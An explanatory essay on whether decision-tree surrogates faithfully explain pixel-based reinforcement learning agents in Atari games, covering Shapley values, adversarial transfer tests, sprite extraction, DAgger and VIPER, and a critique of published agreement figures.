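# Whether surrogate models and adversarial examples reveal shared features in vision-based agents

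## Agents that act on pixels, the models that imitate them, and what it means to share a feature

A surrogate is a simple model that researchers train to predict the outputs of a complicated one, so that they can interpret the simple model instead. Researchers often build surrogates for agents that are neural networks and choose actions based on images from a game screen or camera. Nobody can follow such a network's choices by reading its weights. A surrogate is easier to follow, but it explains the agent only if both models base their decisions on the same properties of the image.

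The video game Pong, in which the agent and the game each use a paddle to hit a ball back and forth, shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) took a network that plays Pong from the screen and averages the perfect score of 21, and trained a decision tree to choose the same moves. Instead of the screen, the tree received the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of its own paddle. It also scored 21, but this doesn't show whether the network, like the tree, uses the ball's position and velocity to choose its moves.

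The scores don't show whether a network is tracking the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation above 99% between their heights. A network could return every shot by lining up with the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball.

### The agent and its input

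An agent's policy is a function that takes the agent's input and returns an action, or a probability for each action. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards such as points. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the policy earns more reward, without anyone telling the network what objects such as balls are.

An Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that one frame shows a ball's position but not its direction, while four consecutive frames let the network detect movement. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. A DQN has one output per action, which estimates future reward,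 and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

A feature is a property of the input that a model's output depends on, such as the ball's height. None of the 28,224 input numbers is the ball's height, so a network that uses the height must compute it from which pixels are bright.

### The surrogate

Each node of a decision tree compares one input with a threshold and sends the case left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) traces one such path for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. At the root, feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the case goes right. It then goes left twice, because feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08. The leaf it reaches holds action 7. These steps are easy to check but hard to interpret, because feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network computed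 from the screen, and it has no name in the game. In a tree over ball and paddle positions, the comparisons are also easy to interpret, although the Pong tree has 769 nodes and few people would read them all.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Bastani and colleagues' tree is a student. An independently trained model learns the same task without access to another model's outputs or weights, so any similarity between the two must come from the task, the data or the training method.

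Researchers usually evaluate a surrogate by action agreement, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. Many papers call this fidelity. High agreement can be easy to achieve. In one of Qian and colleagues' experiments, the agent took the same action throughout the game, so every surrogate matched it trivially.

To summarise what a prediction rests on, many researchers compute Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to one prediction, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. Take an invented Pong model with two inputs, the ball's height and the opponent's height, and a screen for which it gives "up" a probability of 0.90. With neither height known, its average output is 0.40. With only the ball's height known it is 0.70, and with only the opponent's, 0.50. If the ball comes first, it adds 0.30 and the opponent then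 adds 0.20. If the opponent comes first, it adds 0.10 and the ball then adds 0.40. The ball's Shapley value is the average of 0.30 and 0.40, which is 0.35; the opponent's is 0.15; together they make up the whole rise of 0.50. For a set N of n features, with v(C) as the output when only the features in C are known, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

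The catch is in the word "known". A trained model needs all its inputs, so somebody has to decide what stands in for the missing ones. Qian and colleagues average over the states that the agent really visits and that match the known features. Now suppose that the invented model ignores the ball completely, and that the opponent tracks the ball perfectly. Knowing either height gives away the other, so either one alone lifts the output from 0.40 to 0.90. Whichever comes first earns 0.50, the other earns nothing, and each ends up with 0.25. The ball collects half the credit in a model that makes no use of it. (Filling in the missing height at random would avoid this, at the price of feeding the model screens that never occur in play.)

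### An explanation of the wrong model

This matters because people act on surrogates. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that an explanation model with nearly identical outputs "might use completely different features". Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS may depend on those and not on race itself. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) treats this as the normal case, since variables are often correlated and an explanation model can use a different one from the original model.

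Bastani and colleagues also found a mismatch, in a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall in place of the opponent. A 31-node tree and the network it copied both reached the maximum score. A verification program then found a starting position, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss. The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues wanted to run the tree in place of the network, so they needed to repair the tree. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

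### Altered inputs and transfer

If we can't tell two candidate features apart by watching ordinary play, we can alter the input. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to change a given model's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows two against a DQN agent in Pong. In one, the pixel changes are so small that they vanish when the image is converted to the usual 8-bit format, yet the agent misses the ball. In the other, a few pixels change a lot, creating a fake second ball below the real one. The fake ball shows that the agent responds to a ball-like spot, but the faint changes don't point to any feature a person could name.

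An adversarial input made against one model transfers if it also changes another model's output. This suggests testing a surrogate by altering a state until the surrogate's prediction changes, then showing the altered state to the agent and recording whether its action changes too. The change rate is the share of altered states that change the agent's action. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) ran this test on thirteen Atari games in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* because they were concerned that a surrogate might give the right answer for the wrong reason.

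### Three meanings of "the same features"

"The network and the tree use the same features" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest sense is shared information, which means that the property is available to both models. The screen shows the ball and both paddles, so the network has access to all of them. The tree in the opening example receives the ball's position directly. It has no input for the opponent's paddle, although the ball's height predicts that paddle's height quite well. Availability is easy to establish, but it doesn't show that either model uses the property.

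Shared dependence is a stronger claim. It means that changing only that property of the scene changes both outputs. For Pong, there is direct evidence about the agents. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept moving, and agents trained on the normal screen fell to the level of random play. The agents had looked sensible because importance maps, which colour the pixels that matter most to a decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that such maps identify the decisive regions but not the reasoning, and that these agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), an agent that moved by the ball's own position and velocity would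 be unaffected if the opponent started behaving differently. The Pong tree is such an agent by construction, so it can't be used to tell whether the particular network it copied relies on the opponent's paddle.

Dependence also comes in degrees. A model may respond to the ball's height only when the ball is close. Two models may also respond differently to the same edit, with one switching from "up" to "down" and the other from "up" to "stay". A strict version of the claim would require both models to switch to the same new action, which a change rate doesn't measure.

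The strongest claim is shared computation, meaning that both models work out the property internally in a similar way. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns internal activations. Networks can have identical outputs but different activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks that multiply their input by one matrix, W₁, and the result by another, W₂. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations but not the output. For example, a network that doubles its input and then triples it gives the same output as one that triples first, but the intermediate values differ. Braun and colleagues even chose weights for which the hidden activations,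 when plotted, form an elephant, with no effect on the task. This freedom is limited in networks that must also withstand noise in their weights, which have to organise their hidden activations around the task. Matching outputs may well accompany similar activations in some networks, but they don't guarantee them.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull. The picture shows each network's output for every coordinate on the grid, so the two agree on all of them, but their hidden neurons compute strikingly different patterns.

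A test that only supplies inputs and observes outputs can establish shared dependence. This also establishes shared information, because an output can't respond to a property that never reached the model. Such a test can't establish shared computation. That may matter little when comparing a tree with a neural network, since a chain of thresholds and a stack of weighted sums work differently inside anyway.

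The inputs do have to go beyond ordinary play, though. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy one optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. A verification program confirmed that 82 of them choose the same action in every state they can reach during a five-job shift. Yet a gradient-based score ranked the input features differently across these networks, with fuel ahead of the taxi's horizontal position in some and behind it in others. Many of the published differences are swaps like this between neighbouring ranks, which alone would be weak evidence that the networks work differently. Gross and colleagues got stronger evidence by lengthening the shift to seven jobs. Of five networks from the group, one still always finished, one finished 94%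 of the time, one about 18%, and two never did.

### What transfer is evidence of

Sieusahai and Guzdial reason that if the agent uses the surrogate's features, its behaviour should change when the surrogate's prediction does. That is plausible as far as it goes. But the experimenter observes the change and wants to infer the shared feature, which is the reverse step, and an agent can change its action for other reasons:

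- The agent may have been close to a tie between two actions, so that almost any edit would tip it.
- The altered screen may look like nothing in the agent's training, and the agent may behave erratically on all such screens.
- The edit may have moved the ball and the opponent's paddle together. An agent that depends on either one will then respond.
- The new action may not even be new behaviour. Atari's standard controls include some that are redundant in Pong, as Delfosse and colleagues note.

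Transfer is therefore evidence for shared features only to the extent that it is more likely with them than without them, as measured by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that an agent changes its action on 80% of the inputs that flip the surrogate. If random edits of the same size change the agent's action 75% of the time, the 80% is almost worthless as evidence. If random edits do so 10% of the time, it is strong evidence that the surrogate has found something the agent is sensitive to. The 80% can't be interpreted without the rate for random edits.

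That second figure comes from a control comparison, which repeats the measurement with random alterations or on models known to be unrelated. Random alterations need to match the adversarial ones in how much of the screen they disturb and how odd the result looks. Otherwise they account for the near-ties but not for the strange screens. Even a well-matched random control can't separate two features that the edit always changes together. To separate them, the experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed, or use a model known to lack one of them. Delfosse and colleagues built such a model by deleting the opponent from the inputs of one of their readable agents, which could then play Pong whether or not the opponent was visible. If edits aimed at the opponent's paddle changed that agent's action as often as an ordinary agent's, the edits would be disturbing something else on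 the screen.

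## How a readable surrogate is built from pixels

A decision tree can have a rule about the ball only if its inputs include the ball, so building a readable surrogate starts with finding objects on the screen. Sieusahai and Guzdial do this with a short procedure that needs no human labels and stays the same from game to game. They copy Rainbow networks, a successor to DQN that combines several later improvements. They trained a separate agent for a million steps on each of their thirteen games.

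### From a screen to a row of numbers

For each screen, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Shrink the frame from 210 by 160 pixels to 105 by 80.
2. Count the pixels of each colour and take the commonest colour as the background.
3. Scan the other pixels. At the first one that has no group yet, start a group and add its neighbours of the same colour, then their neighbours, until none are left. (This is a depth-first search, which follows one chain of neighbours to its end before going back to try the others.) Each finished group is a sprite.
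4. Record each sprite's position, defined as its lowest and leftmost pixel, and its velocity, which is the change in position since the previous screen.
5. Store these numbers together with the action that the agent chose.

Take an invented Pong screen that has already been through the first step. Most of its 8,400 pixels are brown, so brown is the background. The search then finds seven groups, listed here with columns counted from the left and rows from the top:

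| Sprite | Colour | Position (column, row) | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | white | 40, 53 | 2, 1 |
| Agent's paddle | green | 70, 51 | 0, 2 |
| Opponent's paddle | orange | 8, 55 | 0, 1 |
| Agent's score | green | 58, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Opponent's score | orange | 18, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Upper wall | white | 0, 16 | 0, 0 |
| Lower wall | white | 0, 104 | 0, 0 |

The opponent's paddle and score have the same colour but don't touch, so they become separate sprites. The screen is now 28 numbers. If the agent moved its paddle down in response to this screen, the stored example is those 28 numbers with the label "down".

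Sieusahai and Guzdial collected such examples from 25 episodes per game. To keep the episodes from being nearly identical, they began each with 0 to 24 steps of doing nothing. In a second version, they also used sticky actions, where the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. In this version, they gave the tree the previous action as an extra input.

Sieusahai and Guzdial then fitted a decision tree with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, using its default settings. These don't limit the tree's depth, so it keeps splitting as long as a leaf contains examples of different actions. This is fine for prediction but can produce a tree far too large to read. They print only the top three levels of their tree for Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of blocks.

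Those three levels are mostly about the paddle's position and velocity. For example, the tree predicts that an agent already moving left will keep moving left. Sieusahai and Guzdial think this matches human intuition, and it may. But the paddle's velocity also reflects the agent's last few actions. If the agent tends to hold a direction for several steps, that velocity will predict its next action well, whatever made it start moving.

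### Whether the recoding loses information

Sieusahai and Guzdial offer a proof that their recoding is a bijection, meaning that each screen gives a different set of sprites and that the screen can be rebuilt from its set. They want to show that the sprites are rich enough to support an accurate surrogate. Write F for a frame, as a set of coloured pixels, and t(F) for the set of sprites that the search finds in it. The proof rests on the claim that the sprites together make up the whole frame:

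$$\bigcup_{o\in t(F)} o = F$$

Two different frames can have the same sprites, because the search skips every background pixel, and the background makes up most of the screen. For example, a white ball on a black screen and the same ball on a blue screen both give a single sprite, the ball, so the output doesn't distinguish the two frames.

The repair is easy. Store the background colour B as well, and give that colour to every position that no sprite covers:

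$$F = \bigcup_{o\in t(F)} o \;\cup\; \{(x,y,B) : \text{no sprite covers } (x,y)\}$$

In a game whose background never changes colour, the omission does no harm at all.

Shrinking the frame from 33,600 pixels to 8,400 permanently loses information. Some different full-size screens must become identical, and a one-pixel shift of the ball can disappear. The proof covers only the steps after this one. The agent doesn't receive the full-size screen either, since Rainbow normally uses the same 84 by 84 greyscale images as DQN. These have slightly more columns than the surrogate's frames but fewer rows and no colour, so each model gets some detail that the other lacks. For example, a tree could use colour to separate two sprites that are the same shade of grey in the agent's images.

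Even a perfect recoding would not guarantee a readable surrogate. Shuffling the pixels of every screen into the same scrambled order is also a bijection, but a tree fitted to the result would be unreadable. A bijection keeps the information available but does not show that the agent uses it. The surrogate may not even be accurate, because the tree may need an enormous number of splits to extract the relevant information.

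### Where grouping by colour breaks

The search assumes that an object has one colour and that its pixels touch. It also works best when an object keeps its shape, like the ball in Breakout, or alternates between a few shapes, like the fish in Seaquest. Sieusahai and Guzdial included Boxing and Demon Attack because these games break the assumptions.

In Demon Attack the enemies have several colours, so each one splits into several sprites. Sieusahai and Guzdial point out that the pieces move together, so the tree still gets the enemy's position from any of them. That is a good defence of the tree's predictions, but it works less well for explanations. Shapley values can split the credit between the pieces, as they did between the two heights in the invented Pong model, so an enemy that matters a great deal may show up as four pieces that each matter a little. (The object-swap test picks the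 sprites to alter by their Shapley values, so this could affect which objects it touches.)

Boxing has the opposite problem, because a boxer's outline changes as the arm moves and each new outline counts as a new sprite. One boxer therefore becomes many objects, and the tree gets few examples of each. Without sticky actions, the surrogate agreed with the agent less often in Boxing than in any of the other games.

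Breakout nominally meets the assumptions, but its ball and paddle have the same colour, so the search merges them into one sprite when they touch. At the moment of the hit, arguably the most important in the game, the inputs therefore contain a single combined object instead of a ball and a paddle. Sieusahai and Guzdial noticed this, and they say that anyone who knows the game can recognise the merged shape when it is drawn. But the sprite's position is that of its lowest, leftmost pixel, which normally belongs to the paddle. Only the outline shows where the ball struck, since a hit at the edge gives a different outline from a hit in the middle. A row of touching blocks in one colour is also a single sprite, and its shape changes whenever the ball knocks a block out.

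### Object positions from game memory

One way around these problems is to write an object finder for each game by hand. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built two kinds in *OCAtari*. The first filters the screen by colour and adds knowledge about where each object can be. In Pong, for instance, an orange shape between the two white walls is the opponent's paddle, and one above them is a score. The second reads the console's 128 bytes of memory instead. To find which bytes hold which positions, the researchers let people and programs play, looked for bytes whose values correlated with the objects' positions, and changed bytes one at a time to see what moved.

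The memory reader is about 50 times faster, and it names every object. Across seven games it scored 94% on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. Two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels scored 77% and 31%, because Atari objects are often only a few pixels in size. The 94% was measured against the team's own colour-based finder, so it mainly shows that the two hand-built tools agree. Still, the gap is large enough to explain why researchers who want object positions in Atari often read them from the game's memory.

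However, a surrogate that uses object positions read from memory may predict the agent's action from something the agent can't see at that moment. When ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink or objects pass behind one another, the memory reader still reports positions that the current screen doesn't show. Its designers deliberately kept this behavior because it helps with tracking. A surrogate can also lack information that the agent has, because both finders treat fixed scenery as background. The list of objects therefore leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which the agent sees on every screen.

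Even with perfect positions, a tree that tests one coordinate at a time is badly suited to most games. In the invented Pong screen, the ball is at row 53 and the paddle at row 51, so the paddle should move down. The tree can't directly test whether the ball is lower than the paddle. It has to approximate that comparison with a series of tests, such as whether the ball is below row 50 and, if so, whether the paddle is above row 50, and so on for other heights. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) solves this by adding the difference between every pair of coordinates to the inputs, so the tree can test "ball row minus paddle row" against zero. Subtracting an object's previous position from its present one also gives its velocity.

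The number of differences grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Seaquest's 172 coordinates make 14,706 pairs, and in the largest games the fitting ran out of memory. Kohler and colleagues therefore dropped every coordinate that never changes, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. This left 54 coordinates in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs. With 64 nodes, the resulting trees matched or beat the original network's score in six of eight Atari games, while trees limited to single coordinates always scored far below the network.

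The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues plays perfectly, though each of its tests uses only one coordinate. This seems to conflict with the last result, but their tree is about twelve times as large, which may give it enough steps to imitate a slanted boundary in a game as simple as Pong. The missing differences may also have contributed to the surrogate's poor result on new episodes of Boxing. Sieusahai and Guzdial suspect that it did badly because none of its inputs described one object relative to another.

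All of this makes the tree shorter and its inputs easier to name. But a person chose the input "ball row minus paddle row" because it makes sense to people, and the network may not compute anything like it.

### Features taken from the network

The opposite approach is to start from what the network computes. ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, describes each screen by 16 numbers from a neural network and fits a tree or a regression to them. The surrogate works with features the agent uses if that network is the agent's own, but numbers from a separate network are neither readable nor the agent's.

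ReShap's feature extractor appears to be the agent's own. Qian and colleagues identify it as the standard image encoder in the policy networks of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library. They also compute Shapley values by treating the policy as a function of the extractor's 16 numbers, which makes sense only if the policy acts on them. In the library's default design, a single layer of weighted sums turns the encoder's output into a score for each action. If ReShap keeps that design, the surrogate tree replaces only this last, simplest step, and the network still does nearly all of the computation by turning pixels into features.

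The sprite tree has readable inputs that the agent may not use, whereas the agent very probably does use ReShap's inputs, but nobody can read them. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their Atari features have no explicit meaning. When they had a language model put the tree's decisions into words, the explanation for Ms. Pac-Man was that the agent chose action 7 "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold". This describes the tree correctly but contains nothing about ghosts, pellets or walls.

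They also tested the tree on 50 people. Each participant saw four game states with the tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In the first question, the state was "Feature 2 = 6909.615, Feature 4 = 2007.798, Feature 12 = 15111.683".

These values don't fit the tree the questions are supposed to be about, whose path through features 13, 7 and 11 had no threshold above 20.08. The questions fit a tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026). That tree splits on features 12, 4 and 2, at thresholds in the thousands. The second question can be answered from its published path. Feature 12 is 6892.513, below 14173.283, so the case goes left. Feature 4 is 765.015, below 2304.729, so it goes left again. Feature 2 is 6187.522, below 6694.608,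 which leads to action 7.

The study's results therefore seem to come from the older tree, and the two trees were fitted to very different data. For each of the 36 pairs of Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions, Qian and Zhao looked for one state whose Shapley values lay about midway between those typical of the two actions. They recorded the agent's action in each of these 36 states and fitted the tree to the results. ReShap instead uses every state from 1,000 episodes.

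Whichever tree they saw, participants had to compare three numbers with three thresholds. A person could answer every question correctly without having seen the game. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, so it measured whether people can follow a tree, not whether they had learned anything about the agent.

The same method gives a much more readable result when the inputs have names. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, ReShap's inputs are eight physical quantities, with no image encoder. On one path, the main engine fires if the lander is falling, isn't rotating much in one direction, and is falling faster than a second threshold, and anyone can judge whether that is a sensible reason to fire it.

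Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, checked such explanations against known reasons. In one of their tests, simulated rescue workers searched rooms and cleared rubble according to scripts, so the researchers knew each agent's strategy. They fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour and gave the path for a particular state to a language model, which wrote the explanation. For an agent that explored before clearing anything, they chose 20 states in which its behaviour was ambiguous. Explanations based on the tree named the right strategy in 18 of these states, while explanations based on raw examples of the agent's behaviour named it in none. But the tree-based explanations named the agent's specific goal in only 7.

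This is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The scripts already worked with facts such as "this room is unexplored", and the tree received the same facts, so both used the same definition of a room. An agent trained on pixels may not share that definition.

### Who chooses the training states

Designing a surrogate means choosing both its inputs and the states it learns from. Sieusahai and Guzdial, like Qian and colleagues, fit their surrogates to logged screens that the agent reached by itself. Zhang and colleagues instead used DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older method in which the surrogate also plays.

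*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger to deal with errors that build up. Suppose a student picks the wrong action with probability ε on the screens in a teacher's log, then takes the controls for T steps. A mistake at step t can lead to a screen unlike any in the log, after which all of the remaining T − t actions may be wrong. Summing ε(T − t) over the run gives roughly εT²/2, and Ross and colleagues state the general upper bound as εT². With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that bound is 10 mistakes. If errors didn't build up, the expected number would be 0.1.

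DAgger works in rounds. In the first, the teacher plays, and the student learns from the log. In every later round, the student plays, and the teacher labels each screen the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The student then retrains on all the examples collected so far. At the end, the researcher keeps the best student from any round. The expected damage then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided the teacher could recover quickly from a single wrong action.

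In the paper's kart-racing game, the track floats in space, and a student trained only on a human driver's laps kept falling off. More laps didn't help because they were all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student that walked right up to one had never seen that situation. It stayed stuck there until DAgger supplied the missing examples.

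DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues changed this in VIPER, the method behind their Pong tree, by training more often on states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state s is

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the future reward that the teacher expects from its own choice, and Q(s, a) is what it expects if it takes action a first. Suppose that the ball has just left the agent's paddle, and that the best and worst actions are worth 0.50 and 0.49. The weight is 0.01. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.50 and −0.50, which gives a weight of 1.00. The tree then sees the second state a hundred times as often as the first.

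In their experiments, this made the trees much smaller than DAgger's. For a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but finds that better trees of the same size exist. Kohler and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well in Pong when the trees were the same size. They suggest that their difference inputs, their way of limiting tree size or a teacher with poor reward estimates could explain this. So VIPER probably needs smaller trees than DAgger in some set-ups, but not in general.

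The benefit for explanation is less clear. Sieusahai and Guzdial's tree never plays, so its mistakes can't compound. It only has to predict the agent's actions on screens the agent reached. VIPER's weights could even make the explanation worse, because they reduce the influence of states where the choice of action hardly affects the score, and a surrogate should also describe the agent's habits in those states.

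DAgger improves an explanation by covering a wider range of states. A good Pong player's paddle is usually near the ball's path, so in logged play the paddle's position is a good predictor of the ball's. A student that plays badly leaves the paddle in the wrong place, and the agent's labels for those screens show what the agent does when the paddle is far from the ball's path. The wider range also helps with transfer tests, whose altered screens lie outside normal play, where a surrogate fitted only to logs has little data. Sticky actions widen the range too, since they push the agent into positions it wouldn't have chosen. But neither method can separate features that the game itself ties together, such as the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong.

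## How often surrogates predict the agent's action

A surrogate that explains an agent should at least predict what the agent will do. Sieusahai and Guzdial measured this in two ways. For five-fold testing, they split the data from 25 logged episodes into five parts. For each part, they fitted a tree to the other four and measured how often it predicted the agent's action on the part left out. They also fitted a tree to all 25 episodes and tested it on five new ones, in which the agent did nothing for the first 25 to 29 steps instead of the first 0 to 24.

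The table gives agreement in percent, with a second measure, cross-entropy, in brackets.

| Game | Five-fold | Five-fold, sticky actions | New episodes | New episodes, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 89.5 (3.32) | 81.6 (6.21) | 96.2 (0.27) | 90.0 (3.29) |
| Gopher | 93.5 (2.24) | 84.6 (5.31) | 98.1 (0.21) | 83.4 (5.71) |
| Breakout | 92.3 (2.66) | 85.6 (4.93) | 98.2 (0.16) | 96.3 (1.27) |
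| Star Gunner | 87.5 (4.22) | 73.9 (9.02) | 95.0 (0.15) | 82.4 (6.02) |
| Pong | 90.3 (3.31) | 82.4 (6.08) | 90.0 (0.33) | 83.6 (5.64) |
| Qbert | 97.5 (0.52) | 91.8 (2.83) | 99.1 (0.03) | 97.2 (0.70) |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 (7.05) | 78.0 (7.50) | 99.5 (0.12) | 65.3 (11.7) |
| Seaquest | 93.2 (0.68) | 66.2 (11.7) | 99.0 (0.12) | 72.6 (9.47) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0 (0.47) | 88.7 (3.79) | 97.4 (0.06) | 98.5 (0.12) |
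| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 (0.37) | 88.1 (4.10) | 99.9 (0.32) | 85.5 (4.93) |
| Asterix | 95.7 (0.14) | 91.2 (2.85) | 95.7 (0.14) | 66.9 (10.9) |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 (4.25) | 79.6 (7.03) | 67.8 (0.96) | 64.6 (12.2) |
| Boxing | 74.1 (8.87) | 77.6 (7.73) | 58.0 (1.33) | 76.2 (8.20) |

Without sticky actions, the decision tree's predictions match the agent's actions 90.5% of the time on average in five-fold cross-validation, ranging from 74.1% in Boxing to 98.7% in Kung Fu Master. On new episodes, agreement ranges from 58.0% to 99.9%. These figures are high for a decision tree that copies a deep network. Sticky actions lower cross-validation agreement in every game except Boxing, bringing the average down to 82.3%. In Seaquest, it drops from 93.2% to 66.2%.

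Sieusahai and Guzdial attribute the drop to the greater variety of episodes with sticky actions. That is plausible, and it makes the higher figures less impressive, because without sticky actions the episodes differ mainly in how long the agent waits at the start. A tree can then do well by memorising what the agent did on a nearly identical screen in another episode. The two settings may also involve different agents, because they expected sticky actions to make the agent learn a more general policy, which could be harder to copy.

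### Two kinds of model in one table

Cross-entropy measures how much probability the surrogate gave to the action that the agent actually took. If that probability is pᵢ on screen i, the cross-entropy over n screens is

$$H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

and lower values are better. A fully grown tree normally gives one action a probability of 1 and all the others 0. When it is right, it adds −ln 1, which is 0. When it is wrong, it should add −ln 0, which is infinite, so software commonly replaces the 0 with 10⁻¹⁵ and adds 34.5. The cross-entropy of such a tree is therefore 34.5 times its error rate. In Gopher, the five-fold error rate is 6.49%, and 34.5 × 0.0649 gives 2.24, which is the published value.

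Cross-entropy divided by error rate is between 33 and 35 in seven of the 13 five-fold results without sticky actions, and in 12 of the 13 with them. These results almost certainly come from fully grown trees, and their cross-entropy adds no information beyond the agreement figure. The trees' predicted probabilities also didn't indicate which predictions were wrong. In Seaquest with sticky actions, the tree mispredicted the agent's action on a third of the screens, and it assigned a probability of 1 to nearly all of those wrong predictions.

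The new-episode results without sticky actions don't fit this pattern. A fully grown tree with Boxing's error rate of 42% would have a cross-entropy of about 14.5, but the published value is 1.33. In Kung Fu Master, the published value is 0.32. The model was wrong on only 0.1% of screens, which can add at most about 0.03, so the rest must come from correct predictions to which the model typically gave a probability of only about 75%. Sieusahai and Guzdial mention trying an ensemble of many trees in the same tests. An ensemble gives graded probabilities, so it may have produced this column, though they don't say so.

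The two columns without sticky actions are therefore risky to compare. Agreement in Space Invaders rises from 78.9% to 99.5%, so the error rate falls about 40-fold on episodes that were supposed to be a harder test. A change of model seems unlikely to explain the jump, because Sieusahai and Guzdial say the single tree and the ensemble did about equally well. The Asterix figures are identical in both tests, including the margins of error. Somebody probably copied the row into the five-fold table by mistake, because its cross-entropy is only 3.2 times its error rate, which resembles the ratios in the new-episode column.

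The two columns with sticky actions are easier to compare, since most of their rows use a fully grown tree. According to the text, Sieusahai and Guzdial ran the new-episode test only without sticky actions, but their table has results for both. Average agreement is nearly the same in five-fold testing (82.3%) and on new episodes (81.7%), but individual games vary a lot. Asterix falls from 91.2% to 66.9%, while Ms. Pac-Man rises from 88.7% to 98.5%. Five episodes make a small test, and the stated margin for Asterix is almost seven points either way.

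### Agreement that takes no skill

Suppose that an agent moves right on 85% of screens. A model that always answers "right" without looking at the screen will agree with it 85% of the time. This figure, the share of the agent's most common action, is the majority-action baseline. If A is a surrogate's agreement and M is the baseline, the share of the baseline's errors that the surrogate removes is

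$$\frac{A-M}{1-M}$$

A surrogate that predicts the agent's action 90% of the time makes a third fewer errors than a baseline that is right 85% of the time, and 83% fewer than one that is right 40% of the time.

Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report this baseline for any game. They note that even their Boxing surrogate beats random chance, but random chance is much easier to beat. In a game with nine actions, guessing evenly among them is right 11% of the time, whatever the agent does. They also don't report how well the agents played. After only a million steps of training, some of the agents may well have favoured one action, which would make the surrogate's agreement look better than it was.

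Qian and colleagues found an extreme case of this in their ReShap experiments with agents trained by A2C, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and their Road Runner agent took action 4 in all 278,159. The tree fitted to each agent has a single leaf, so it always predicts that action and matches the agent 100% of the time. The majority-action baseline also scores 100%, so Qian and colleagues rightly treat both results as uninformative.

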